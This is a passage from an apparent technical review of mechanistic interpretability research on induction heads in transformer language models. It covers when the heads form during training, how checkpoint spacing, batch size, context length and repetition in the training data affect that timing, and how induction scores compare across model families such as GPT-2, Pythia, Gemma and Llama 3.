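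Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so their results don't show how much the point at which induction heads form varies by chance. All models trained on a given dataset also saw the same examples in the same order. An unusually repetitive stretch of text after two billion tokens, for example, could have caused them all to form induction heads at that point. The researchers partly addressed this possibility by training another set of small models only on internet books, and the phase change developed in the same way. They had no such comparison for the full-scale models.

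Induction heads and the in-context gain may also have a common cause. The phase change might be the point at which a network first learns to use one layer's output in another. Induction heads need that ability, but so would many other mechanisms, some of which could be responsible for part of the gain. Observing the models during training cannot separate these explanations, however many snapshots there are.

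### The same date in Pythia

The research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each model in its Pythia suite, which let outside researchers look for the phase change in models that Anthropic had not trained. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used these checkpoints to follow the internal mechanisms of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. It also tested the performance of models with up to 12 billion parameters, but did not search those above 2.8 billion for circuits because of the computation required.

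Tigges and colleagues studied how models carry out particular tasks, two of which rely on induction heads, rather than simply scoring every head in every model. One task uses the John and Mary sentences described earlier for GPT-2, where the model should name Mary as the recipient. In the other, the model completes the end date of a war that began in 1732 and should choose a year after '32. At each checkpoint, the researchers searched for the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. They tested a set by replacing the activity on all other connections with activity from an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gave the drink.

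Tigges and colleagues gave every head in this set an induction score based on the prefix-matching score from 2022. They added up the scores at each checkpoint and scaled the totals to make checkpoints comparable. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, which they describe as a replication of the earlier finding. Immediately afterward, these models became able to choose a later year.

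The heads did not appear earlier in large models than in small ones. Beyond a certain size, larger models also learned the tasks no faster, and sometimes more slowly. On the John and Mary task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters improved about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often they are needed in the training data. All Pythia models trained on the same data, so they would learn common skills at similar times whatever their size.

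This is useful support from an independent set of models, but the method was not designed to date induction heads precisely. A head counts only if it belongs to the circuit for a task, and Tigges and colleagues note that circuits found before a model can do the task are generally not meaningful. The method might therefore miss an induction head that formed before the model could use it for either task. Because of the scaling, the results also don't show the heads' absolute strength. Individual heads start and stop performing the function later in training, so the total describes the function rather than any fixed group of heads. Tigges and colleagues also caution that their results come from a single family, whose members share an architecture and a training setup.

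### What checkpoint spacing does to the figure

The more serious limit is the spacing of the checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved the models at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so step 512 comes at about 1.07 billion tokens and the next checkpoint, step 1,000, at about 2.1 billion. A head that formed at 1.2 billion tokens and one that formed at 2 billion would both first appear at step 1,000, so a researcher would date both to 2.1 billion.

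Anthropic's full-scale models happen to have nearly the same gaps between snapshots. Their early steps were half as large, at about 1.05 million tokens, and each snapshot came at twice the step number of the one before. The dates in the table were calculated from these figures.

| Tokens seen | Full-scale Anthropic models (up to 810M parameters) | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 billion | step 512 | step 256 |
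| 1.07 billion | step 1,024 | step 512 |
| 2.1 billion | step 2,048 | step 1,000 |
| 4.2–4.3 billion | step 4,096 | step 2,000 |
| 6.3 billion | none | step 3,000 |
| 8.4–8.6 billion | step 8,192 | step 4,000 |

Between 1 and 5 billion tokens, both groups of researchers had only three checkpoints of their large models, at almost the same token counts. If heads formed at 2.3 billion tokens in one family and at 4 billion in the other, the two records would look the same. The agreement therefore shows only that the heads form at token counts within a factor of about two of each other, which is still interesting for models that range from millions to billions of parameters.

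The effect gets worse when researchers skip some checkpoints to save computation. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined the one-billion-parameter Pythia model at about ten points in training. Xu measured each head's selectivity, the ratio between its attention to the correct earlier token and its attention to other positions. The finished model's strongest induction head had a selectivity of 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens and 172 at the next point, 6.3 billion. Xu counts a head as formed once its selectivity is at least 50, and therefore dates this head's formation to about 6 billion tokens. But Xu also examined step 1,000, at 2.1 billion tokens, in a separate check of the measure's background noise. The strongest head in the model at that step already had a selectivity of 125, and 20 heads scored above the noise level. At least one strong induction head had therefore formed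 by about a third of the 6 billion tokens Xu reports.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make separate events look simultaneous. Many heads in trained models become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. In the Pythia checkpoints Xu analyzed, the first sizeable group of sinks appears together with the induction heads, at 6.3 billion training tokens. Xu attributes this to the gap between checkpoints rather than to a single transition. In OLMo, another open model family, the same analysis finds three induction heads in place by 23 billion tokens, while the share of heads acting as sinks jumps later, from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion.

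Even with a denser record of attention, dates based on a model's outputs could still be wrong, because a model may hold the right information before the matrix that turns its final vectors into logits has developed enough to produce the right answer. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied how this matrix develops during training. In three Pythia models, it reorganised most strongly between steps 512 and 1,600, or about 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens, which is when induction heads are thought to form. At step 1,000, the Pythia model with one billion parameters continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". When He and colleagues fed the same internal vector through the finished model's matrix, "are" scored higher than "is".

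This problem affects the in-context gain, the copying score and circuit searches that rely on task performance, but not the prefix-matching score, which uses only attention weights. Some of the apparent new ability in this period could come from the output matrix catching up with the rest of the network.

### Other public checkpoints

Few other public models would settle the date. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine Pythia training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, but kept the same 154 checkpoints, so the timing is no finer. Trott's date of roughly two billion tokens for previous-token heads across Pythia seeds is subject to the same gap between checkpoints.

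Most other developers began saving later or less often, as the lists in Xu's paper and in that of He and colleagues show.

| Models | Early public checkpoints |
|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | first at 2 billion tokens |
| TinyLlama | first at 10 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | first at 20 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | one about every 94 billion tokens |
| Olmo 3 | none between step 0 and step 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000 |

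The first checkpoint of the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo model is at about 4 billion tokens, which is too late to show a change that is over by then in Pythia. OLMo 1B is a borderline case, and Xu's results for it are inconsistent. By one count, one of the three induction heads in the final model is already present at the first checkpoint, but elsewhere Xu says the function appears at about 10 billion tokens.

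OLMo 2 looks the most promising, with several checkpoints before step 1,000. He et al. used those in the table to study the output matrix rather than induction heads. Even this selection has no checkpoints between steps 150 and 600, a fourfold increase in training. Comparisons across many families tend to use checkpoints that are even further apart. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covers OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project, but samples them only about every 20 billion tokens, so the whole phase change happens before the first sample.

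Some researchers have therefore trained their own models. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports hints of the change in Pythia's public checkpoints. The team then retrained the smallest Pythia design, with 14 million parameters, and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000, often enough to see the order of events. The induction scores of certain heads began to rise just before repeated tokens in different sequences started to influence one another's learning. The larger Pythia models lack such a detailed record, though this one covers only one very small network.

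### Induction heads after far fewer tokens

The clearest evidence that 2 billion tokens is not a fixed threshold comes from work on human reading. Psycholinguists use language models to predict how long people look at each word. Pythia models' predictions improve until about 2 billion tokens of training and then worsen, and some researchers thought this number was significant in itself. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) suspected that it was just the point at which Pythia models form specialised attention heads.

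Aoyama and Wilcox trained small models of the GPT-2 design and saved them at 500,000 tokens and at each doubling up to 256 million. They dated the phase change to the first checkpoint where the prefix-matching score, measured on 50 random tokens repeated once, passed a set threshold. In Pythia, this was at about 2 billion tokens. Their analysis of individual heads in the GPT-2-style models centres on a change at 64 million, about a thirtieth as much text. On three of the four collections of reading times, each model best predicted human reading around its phase change. They considered BLOOM, another public model, but left it out because its checkpoints probably all come after the change.

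*What Survives the Reset* (2026), which studies whether earlier training on other material gives a model a head start, reports an even lower figure. The comparison models, without that training, formed induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words into training. A word is often more than one token, but this is still far below 2 billion tokens. Models first trained on English formed the heads sooner. Their advantage in loss peaked at about 30% while only they had induction heads, and most of it disappeared once the comparison models had formed their own.

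These models differ from Pythia in size, data and training settings, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. Aoyama and Wilcox found that when induction heads appear depends on the number of weight updates as well as the number of tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that with smaller batches and shorter contexts, they appear after fewer tokens but more training steps. All the Pythia models used the same batch size and the same data in the same order. Anthropic's full-scale models all processed the same number of tokens per step for their first 2.15 billion tokens. The similar timing within each family is therefore evidence that model size has little effect on when induction heads appear if the rest of the training recipe stays the same.

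## Training experiments that move or prevent the change

To find out what determines when induction heads form, several groups have changed the architecture, the training settings or the training text and checked whether the heads then form earlier, later or not at all. Training records alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

### Mixing each key with the one before it

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that it no longer needs a previous-token head. Normally, the key at "leys" contains nothing about the preceding "urs" unless an earlier layer has put it there. They replaced each head's keys with a mixture:

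$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns in training, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The paper calls the mixed key a smeared key. The first token keeps its own key. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.2, the key at "leys" is mostly the key for "urs", and the key at "urs" is mostly the key for "D". A query for "urs" then matches the key at "leys" best, so a single layer is enough for induction.

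With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the in-context gain, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The rest of the design and training matched that of the small models described above.

The result counts against one rival explanation of the phase change, that the gain appears when a network first learns to use one attention layer's output in another. A one-layer model developed the gain without an earlier attention layer to use. The result is weaker evidence for induction heads in particular, because a smeared key makes the preceding token available for any purpose. Olsson and colleagues also present these models only with one or two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain, and that larger models may well use other mechanisms as well.

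### Changing the batch size and the context length

Training updates a model's weights after each batch of text. The number of tokens per update is the batch size (the number of sequences in a batch) times the context length (the number of tokens in each sequence). *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider, varies batch size and context length separately. Most of its models are two-layer GPT-2-style networks with 50 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens of English web text.

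The researchers trained six combinations of settings with three random seeds each. For each run, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight lines to the curve, one each for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. They took the start of the rise as the time when induction heads emerge. The table converts the paper's averages into updates and tokens, and its last column gives the predictions of a formula explained below.

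| Batch size | Context length | Updates before the rise | Tokens before the rise | Tokens by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 407 million |

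These two settings alone moved the start of the rise from 21 million to 426 million tokens. When each update covers more text, the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. The random seed mattered much less, with a standard deviation across the three seeds of about 2% to 16% of the number of updates.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider summarised the pattern in a formula. If $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length, the number of updates $U$ and the number of tokens $N$ before the rise are

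$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad N = U B C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

with $T = e^{13.26}$, or about 574,000. Doubling the batch size raises the predicted number of tokens by 55%, and doubling the context length raises it by 30%. They fitted the formula to 35 models. Of these, 29 were their own, with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters, and the other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion.

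Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the observed count is the number of updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$, and the prediction uses the same $B$ and $C$. In five harder tests, the formula was fitted to 28 of the models and used to predict the number of updates for the other seven. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still very good for a formula with only two inputs.

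### How far model size matters

The researchers first included model size in the formula, then dropped it because it made no significant difference. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, which implies almost no effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.130 to 0.125. Within that interval, a model a hundred times larger could start forming induction heads after anywhere from 45% fewer to 78% more updates.

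For models above 350 million parameters, the formula is based only on Pythia, whose widely spaced checkpoints could hide differences between sizes. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained four small Pythia models with the original settings and data order, saving checkpoints much more often. For each size, they chose one strong induction head and marked the window in which its score rose steeply. The window ended near step 2,000 in the model with 14 million parameters, step 1,200 at 31 million, step 1,000 at 70 million and step 800 at 160 million. The end of the window thus fell from about 4.2 billion training tokens to 1.7 billion as model size increased.

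These steps are rounded and describe single heads, and Chen and colleagues chose the windows to limit computation rather than to compare model sizes. The two smallest models also fall outside the formula's range. Still, the windows suggest that below roughly 100 million parameters, smaller models take longer to form the heads even when trained on the same text in the same way.

In all four models, the corresponding window for a previous-token head ended before the induction head's, by 100 steps in three models and 800 in the smallest. Muşat and colleagues had instead derived that the previous-token step develops last in their simplified model. Language models can also use the preceding token for other purposes, such as recognising common phrases, so a previous-token head can help them before any induction head exists.

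### What the formula gives for Pythia and Anthropic's models

The formula can also be applied to the two families whose training records gave the usual date. The paper prints neither of the following figures; they come from entering each family's settings. All the Pythia models used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each:

$$N = 574{,}000 \times 1024^{0.63} \times 2048^{0.38} \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens}$$

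This corresponds to about step 390. The unrounded coefficients give 0.86 billion tokens. The prediction is not independent, because the fit included six of the Pythia models. It does not contradict the usual date of about 2 billion tokens, which refers to the first checkpoint with strong induction heads rather than the start of the rise.

Anthropic's full-scale models processed about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step during the period in question:

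$$N = 574{,}000 \times 128^{0.63} \times 8192^{0.38} \approx 0.37 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The window Olsson and colleagues give in their main text starts at 2.5 billion tokens, nearly seven times as late. Their small models had the same context length and about as many tokens per step, but the change still did not begin until about 1 billion tokens.

The gap arises partly because the formula dates the first upturn in one head's score, whereas Olsson and colleagues placed their window where the in-context gain rose fastest. But the formula probably also fails at Anthropic's settings. Anthropic's context length is four times the longest in the fit, and the table already shows larger updates bringing less benefit. At a batch size of 16, increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should cut the number of updates by 35%, but it cut them by 11%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512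 sequences should cut them by 40%, but it cut them by 16%. If the number of updates stopped falling at about 800, Anthropic's models would start forming heads at about 0.84 billion tokens, much closer to what the small models did.

The learning rate also took longer to reach its full value in Anthropic's small models (1.5 billion tokens) than in the runs of Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (about 10 million tokens). The GPT-2 design and Anthropic's encode position differently too. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

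A very long context might delay the heads. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which only one input token matters and the model has to learn to attend to it. This attention emerges later when the context is longer, whereas on web text the heads emerged after fewer updates with longer contexts. In the task, a longer context mainly adds irrelevant tokens to search through. In ordinary text, it also brings more tokens per update and more repetition, both of which help. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider suggest that these two benefits level off while the search keeps getting harder. In one of their series of runs, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads did emerge later at the long end, but they stress that they have not shown why.

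If the formula is roughly right, the point at which induction heads usually form depends on the training recipe and is not a general property of transformers. They may appear at roughly 2 billion tokens in both Pythia and Anthropic's full-scale models simply because both used between one and two million tokens per update. Training the same networks with much smaller batches should produce induction heads after far fewer tokens.

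### Which text produces the heads

When Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider cut the context to 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. More than 95% of web text passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so there is nothing for the heads to predict. A short context alone does not prevent induction. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reports that models easily learn it from an artificial dataset with a context of four tokens.

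To separate repetition from length, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider kept the batch size and context length fixed and selected pieces of text with or without a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher, but had no clear effect on when the rise began. When only 30% of the pieces contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

They then measured repetition more precisely, with two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. *Reliability* is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw a dog, the cat ate fish", which has ten tokens if the comma counts as one, "the" and "cat" occur a second time, so the frequency is 0.2. "The" is again followed by "cat", but "cat" is now followed by "ate" instead of "saw", so the reliability is 0.5.

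The researchers generated artificial text with prescribed values of both, using statistics on which tokens follow which in real web text, and trained 60 small models on it. Frequency and reliability had to be high enough together. Writing $P_A$ for frequency and $P_B$ for reliability, the boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.5, the required reliability is about 0.20, and at a frequency of 0.1 it is about 0.37. Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but only the first produced induction heads. This makes sense because copying gives mostly wrong predictions when repeated tokens are usually followed by something new.

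However, the boundary does not hold for natural text. In 64-token pieces, the length used for the artificial text, the paper's counts for web text give a frequency of about 0.17 and a reliability of about 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, but models trained on this web text with a context of 64 still formed induction heads. A likely reason is that the artificial text spreads repetition evenly over all tokens, while in real text some names and phrases recur very reliably and most words do not. These reliable cases may train the heads even though the average reliability is low.

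In a final set of artificial languages, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider controlled whether the next token depended on the current one before imposing any repetition. Without that dependence, no head scored well on prefix matching, even when repetition was very high. But the heads' outputs and the models' predictions still showed induction-like behaviour. The researchers cannot explain this, and raise the possibility of an alternative mechanism. A survey that relied on prefix-matching scores to detect induction heads would miss such a mechanism.

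### Tracing the heads to training examples

Chen and colleagues worked with Pythia's real training data and asked which examples in it strengthen an induction head. Their method estimates the influence of an example $z$ as

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the example, and $f$ measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. The two gradients describe how each quantity responds to small changes in the head's weights, and $H$, which describes the curvature of the loss, corrects for some weights being more sensitive than others. An example scores highly if learning from it makes the head copy better. The calculation covers only the head's own weights, so it leaves out effects through earlier heads.

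The highest-scoring examples were extremely repetitive. They included XML files, program code, LaTeX documents, database entries and repeated strings of meaningless characters. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

Influence scores are only estimates, so Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining. When they stopped the model from learning from the highest-scoring examples, at most about 10% of the total, induction heads formed later or more weakly. Adding extra copies of these examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random examples had almost no effect. They also tested examples chosen without influence scores but matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area and other properties. These had a smaller effect than the highest-scoring examples, so the number of repeated pairs does not fully explain what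 makes an example useful. Zucchet and colleagues also found that repetition speeds up learning in their task, both within a single context and across the training data.

No special passage triggered the change. High-scoring examples were spread evenly over the training data, and those from before or after the steep rise worked about as well as those from the middle of it. The head's score kept rising even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from 95% of the examples in the window, and models with and without the extra examples eventually reached similar scores. These results make it unlikely that one unusual stretch of text determined when the change happened in every model in a family.

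The useful examples were also much the same for different heads and different models. Examples chosen for one induction head strengthened others in the same network. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from the best examples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in all four model sizes. In the largest of the four, it worked better than text based on that model's own best examples, which raised the score by less than 3%.

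In-context learning changed along with the heads, in both directions. Chen and colleagues measured it as the difference between the loss at the 500th token and the average loss over the first 50, and they regard the result as direct evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. This is stronger evidence than observing that the two change at the same time during training. But repetitive text could strengthen the heads and also improve the predictions of late tokens in other ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

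### Three parts that have to form together

If the useful examples arrive at a steady rate, something else must make the change abrupt. In an earlier study, *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) traced the abruptness to the way the parts of the circuit depend on one another. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. For a long time, the model guessed between the two labels it had seen. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose from 50% to almost 100%.

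In a technique they call clamping, Singh and colleagues overwrote part of the network's computation with the ideal result throughout training, so the model only had to learn the rest. Without clamping, the drop in loss took about 200,000 iterations. When they supplied the output of the previous-token head, the drop took about 75,000 iterations but was still abrupt. When they supplied everything needed to find the right label, leaving the model only the copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

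They concluded that three parts interact by fetching the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the result to the output. A simplified version of their mathematical example shows why this causes a delay. Suppose a model has to make the product of three numbers, $abc$, equal to 1, and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. The gradient for $a$ is $-(1-abc)\,bc$. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, then $bc$ is only 0.01, so $a$ hardly changes. Each number grows slowly until the others have grown, and then all three rise quickly. This explanation is compatible with Lavie and colleagues' finding that the previous-token step can switch abruptly by itself.

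Clamping also showed why some data delay the heads. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. Anthropic's models had a vocabulary of about 65,500 tokens, compared with GPT-2's 50,257, so vocabulary size could explain a little of the gap between the formula and Anthropic's dates.

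The trained network had more induction heads than it needed. All the second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy alone, but the others together did about as well without it. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active throughout training, the network learned the task whichever head they chose, but later than with all of them active. Three previous-token heads in the first layer fed the induction heads through many-to-many connections. The two-head circuit therefore describes what the network computes rather than a fixed pair of heads.

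Chen and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia. In the 14-million-parameter model, changing the training data shifted most heads' induction scores slightly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads lost much of their induction behaviour while others gained it.

Researchers can also transplant the circuit instead of waiting for it to form. *What Survives the Reset* describes copying the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the first-layer components that feed both from a model trained on English into a randomly initialized network. After 30 million words of further training, the new network had about 80% of the advantage that a model that inherited everything had over an ordinary one. By 300 million words, even the model that inherited everything was only about 1% better than the ordinary one on the paper's measure of prediction.

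Training procedures can also determine where in the network the heads end up. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examines models that start shallow and grow during training by copying existing layers. Early additions briefly disrupt prefix matching. Most of the strongest induction heads in the finished models descend from copies of early ones, so they recur at regular intervals up the network. A comparable model trained at full depth from the start does not show this pattern.

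## Induction scores in finished models of different families

Researchers have scored heads in many more model families than they have followed through training. Few developers publish early checkpoints, but anyone can score a finished model whose weights are public. A score shows whether the model has heads that attend in the induction pattern, but not when those heads formed or what supplies their keys.

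### From GPT-2 to Llama 3

Tom Lieberum's comment on the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues reports the first search of this kind, in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model family from EleutherAI. Lieberum gave the models the opening of Harry Potter with its first paragraph repeated, then checked where each head attended and how it changed the logits. Candidate induction heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. In two of them, one in GPT-2 XL and one in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, nearly every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it in the first copy.

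The widest survey is Nanda's *Induction Mosaic*, which gave about 40 open models a sequence of repeated random tokens and shows each model's induction scores as a heatmap with one cell per head. The heatmaps make it easy to see where in a network the high scores are. But some of the models are small networks that Nanda trained for interpretability research, in series that differ mainly in depth and MLP design, so the number of independent cases is well below 40.

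*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) reports scores for eight small models from three families, GPT-2, Pythia and Meta's OPT. Each model had a head scoring at least 0.869, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports scores for all 208 heads of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The highest was 0.94, for head 0 in layer 15. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) scored two larger models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 heads. Both had heads with notably high scores in various layers. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) counted the induction heads in standard 1.7-billion-parameter transformers they had trained for comparison with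 an altered design described below.

| Family | Size | Heads in total | Top score, or heads above a threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (distilgpt2) | 82M | 72 | 0.946 | Saldaña Ulloa |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 144 | 0.935 | Saldaña Ulloa |
| GPT-2 (medium) | 355M | 384 | 0.964 | Saldaña Ulloa |
| OPT | 125M | 144 | 0.937 | Saldaña Ulloa |
| OPT | 350M | 384 | 0.949 | Saldaña Ulloa |
| Pythia | 70M | 48 | 0.869 | Saldaña Ulloa |
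| Pythia | 160M | 144 | 0.978 | Saldaña Ulloa |
| Pythia | 410M | 384 | 0.971 | Saldaña Ulloa |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 208 | 0.94 | Adler and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 1,024 | 0.98; about 3% of heads at 0.3 or more | Crosbie and Shutova |
| Standard transformers trained for the study | 1.7B | – | 13 to 15 heads above 0.3 | Godey and Artzi |

Other studies report induction heads without comparable numbers. *FlexModel* (2023) introduces software for examining models too large for a single processor and demonstrates it by searching for induction heads in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) ranks the heads of Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b by how well they copy exact tokens, and distinguishes these token-copying heads from heads that copy a word's meaning. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) finds several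 induction heads in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B.

This is strong evidence that heads with the right attention pattern recur. Developers in several countries trained these models on different data, with different tokenisers and position encodings. No survey here reports a standard language model of normal depth without such heads. However, the cases are not all independent. For example, Distilgpt2 was trained to imitate GPT-2, and the three Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order.

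The strongest heads also tend to be at a similar relative depth. In the 12-layer GPT-2, Adler and colleagues list induction heads in layers 5, 6 and 7, and the top head of Pythia-160m is in layer 4 of 12. Lieberum's two examples are in layer 21 of 48 and layer 12 of 32, and Gemma's strongest head is in layer 15 of 26. All of these layers are between about a third and three-fifths of the way through the model. The pattern is loose, since *FlexModel* reports several induction heads in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Gemma has weaker heads as low as layer 4 and as high as layer 22.

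### Removing the top head

A high induction score does not show how much a model relies on the head. To test this, Saldaña Ulloa set the output of each model's top-scoring head to zero and measured how much worse the model did on an artificial copying task. The same was done with 24 randomly chosen heads for comparison.

Removing the top head did significantly more damage than removing a random one in OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. The effect was weak or absent in the three GPT-2 models, and the smallest of the full GPT-2 models copied slightly better without its top head, which had an induction score of 0.935. Removing the top head from Pythia-70m did a lot of damage, but not significantly more than removing a random head. That model has only 48 heads, so each one probably matters more.

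Even the largest clear effect, in Pythia-160m, was only about 9% of the intact model's score on the task. This is probably because other induction heads take over when one is removed, as they did in the small network that Singh and colleagues trained. If so, removing one head is a poor test of whether the heads matter as a group.

Saldaña Ulloa also removed the MLP in the same layer as the top head, and describes the damage as comparable to or greater than that from removing the head, but the results vary by model. Removing the MLP did more damage in five of the eight models, including all three GPT-2 models. Removing the head did more damage in the three models where its effect was significant, and in Pythia-160m it did about two and a half times as much as removing the MLP (1.65 against 0.65). The comparison is also uneven, because the MLP in a model of that size has 24 times as many weights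 as a single head. The test does show that copying in these models depends on more than attention, which the weight analyses of attention-only networks could not show.

### What the scores leave open

The surveys used different test sequences. Crosbie and Shutova repeated 50 random tokens four times. Godey and Artzi repeated each sequence once but varied its length. Their counts of 13 to 15 heads come from sequences of 128 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the standard model with full attention predicted the repeated half worse than uniform guessing among all tokens would (a loss of 13.8 nats against 10.8), although this length was within its training context. Testing only short sequences would therefore wrongly suggest that this model has a general ability to copy.

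Counts also depend on the threshold. Both studies that report counts use 0.3, which some heads with a different known role would pass. Adler and colleagues report induction scores between 0.15 and 0.45 for GPT-2's name movers, which are later heads that copy the right name to the output in the John and Mary sentences described earlier. In Gemma, they count three induction heads besides the one at 0.94, with scores of 0.33, 0.35 and 0.37. Raising the threshold to 0.4 would exclude all three. Other Gemma heads could score between 0.37 and 0.94, because the published list gives induction scores only for the top 15 heads ranked by another measure.

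The top score raises a further problem, because it is a maximum, and a maximum tends to rise with the number of heads. Suppose that every head in a network independently had a 1% chance of becoming a strong induction head. A network with $n$ heads would then contain at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

If each head independently had a 1% chance of a high induction score, the chance of at least one high-scoring head would be 38% for the 48 heads of Pythia-70m, 76% for the 144 heads of GPT-2, and more than 99.99% for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B. Real heads do not develop independently, but the calculation shows why a top score of 0.98 is less impressive in a large model than in a small one. A top score shows that at least one such head exists but not how common such heads are, so the share of heads above a threshold allows a fairer comparison across sizes. The share is about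 3% for Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30 heads, and at least 2% for Gemma-2-2B.

The most serious limitation is that nearly all the scores measure only attention. Crosbie and Shutova argue that prefix matching identifies induction heads more specifically than copying does, because many heads of little relevance also score highly for copying. That is a good reason not to rely on the copying score alone, but using only prefix matching leaves copying, the other half of the definition, untested. They acknowledge in a footnote that their scores are a proxy and that a true induction head has to be verified mechanistically.

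Chen and colleagues looked for the training examples that strengthen an induction head. When their method considered only the head's attention pattern, the examples it selected worked less well than those from the full version, which also considers what the head writes. Unlike most surveys of released models, Lieberum's checked both halves of the definition, the attention pattern and what the head writes, but it gives no scores.

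Two heads with identical high scores could also make different predictions from the same passage of ordinary text. In a repeated random sequence, each token is followed by the same token every time, but in real text a name may have occurred five times with five different words after it. Saanum and Schulz found that the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B use different strategies in such cases, depending on the context.

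Some of these heads are also nearly inactive most of the time. Adler and colleagues compared what each head adds at a given token with what its average behaviour over a large body of text would predict. On ordinary text, Gemma's strongest induction head ranked 203rd of 208 heads by deviation from this prediction. It deviates mainly when something repeats. Because the random-token test consists entirely of repetition, it shows that such a head can perform induction but gives little idea of how often it does so on ordinary text.

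### Compressed keys and values

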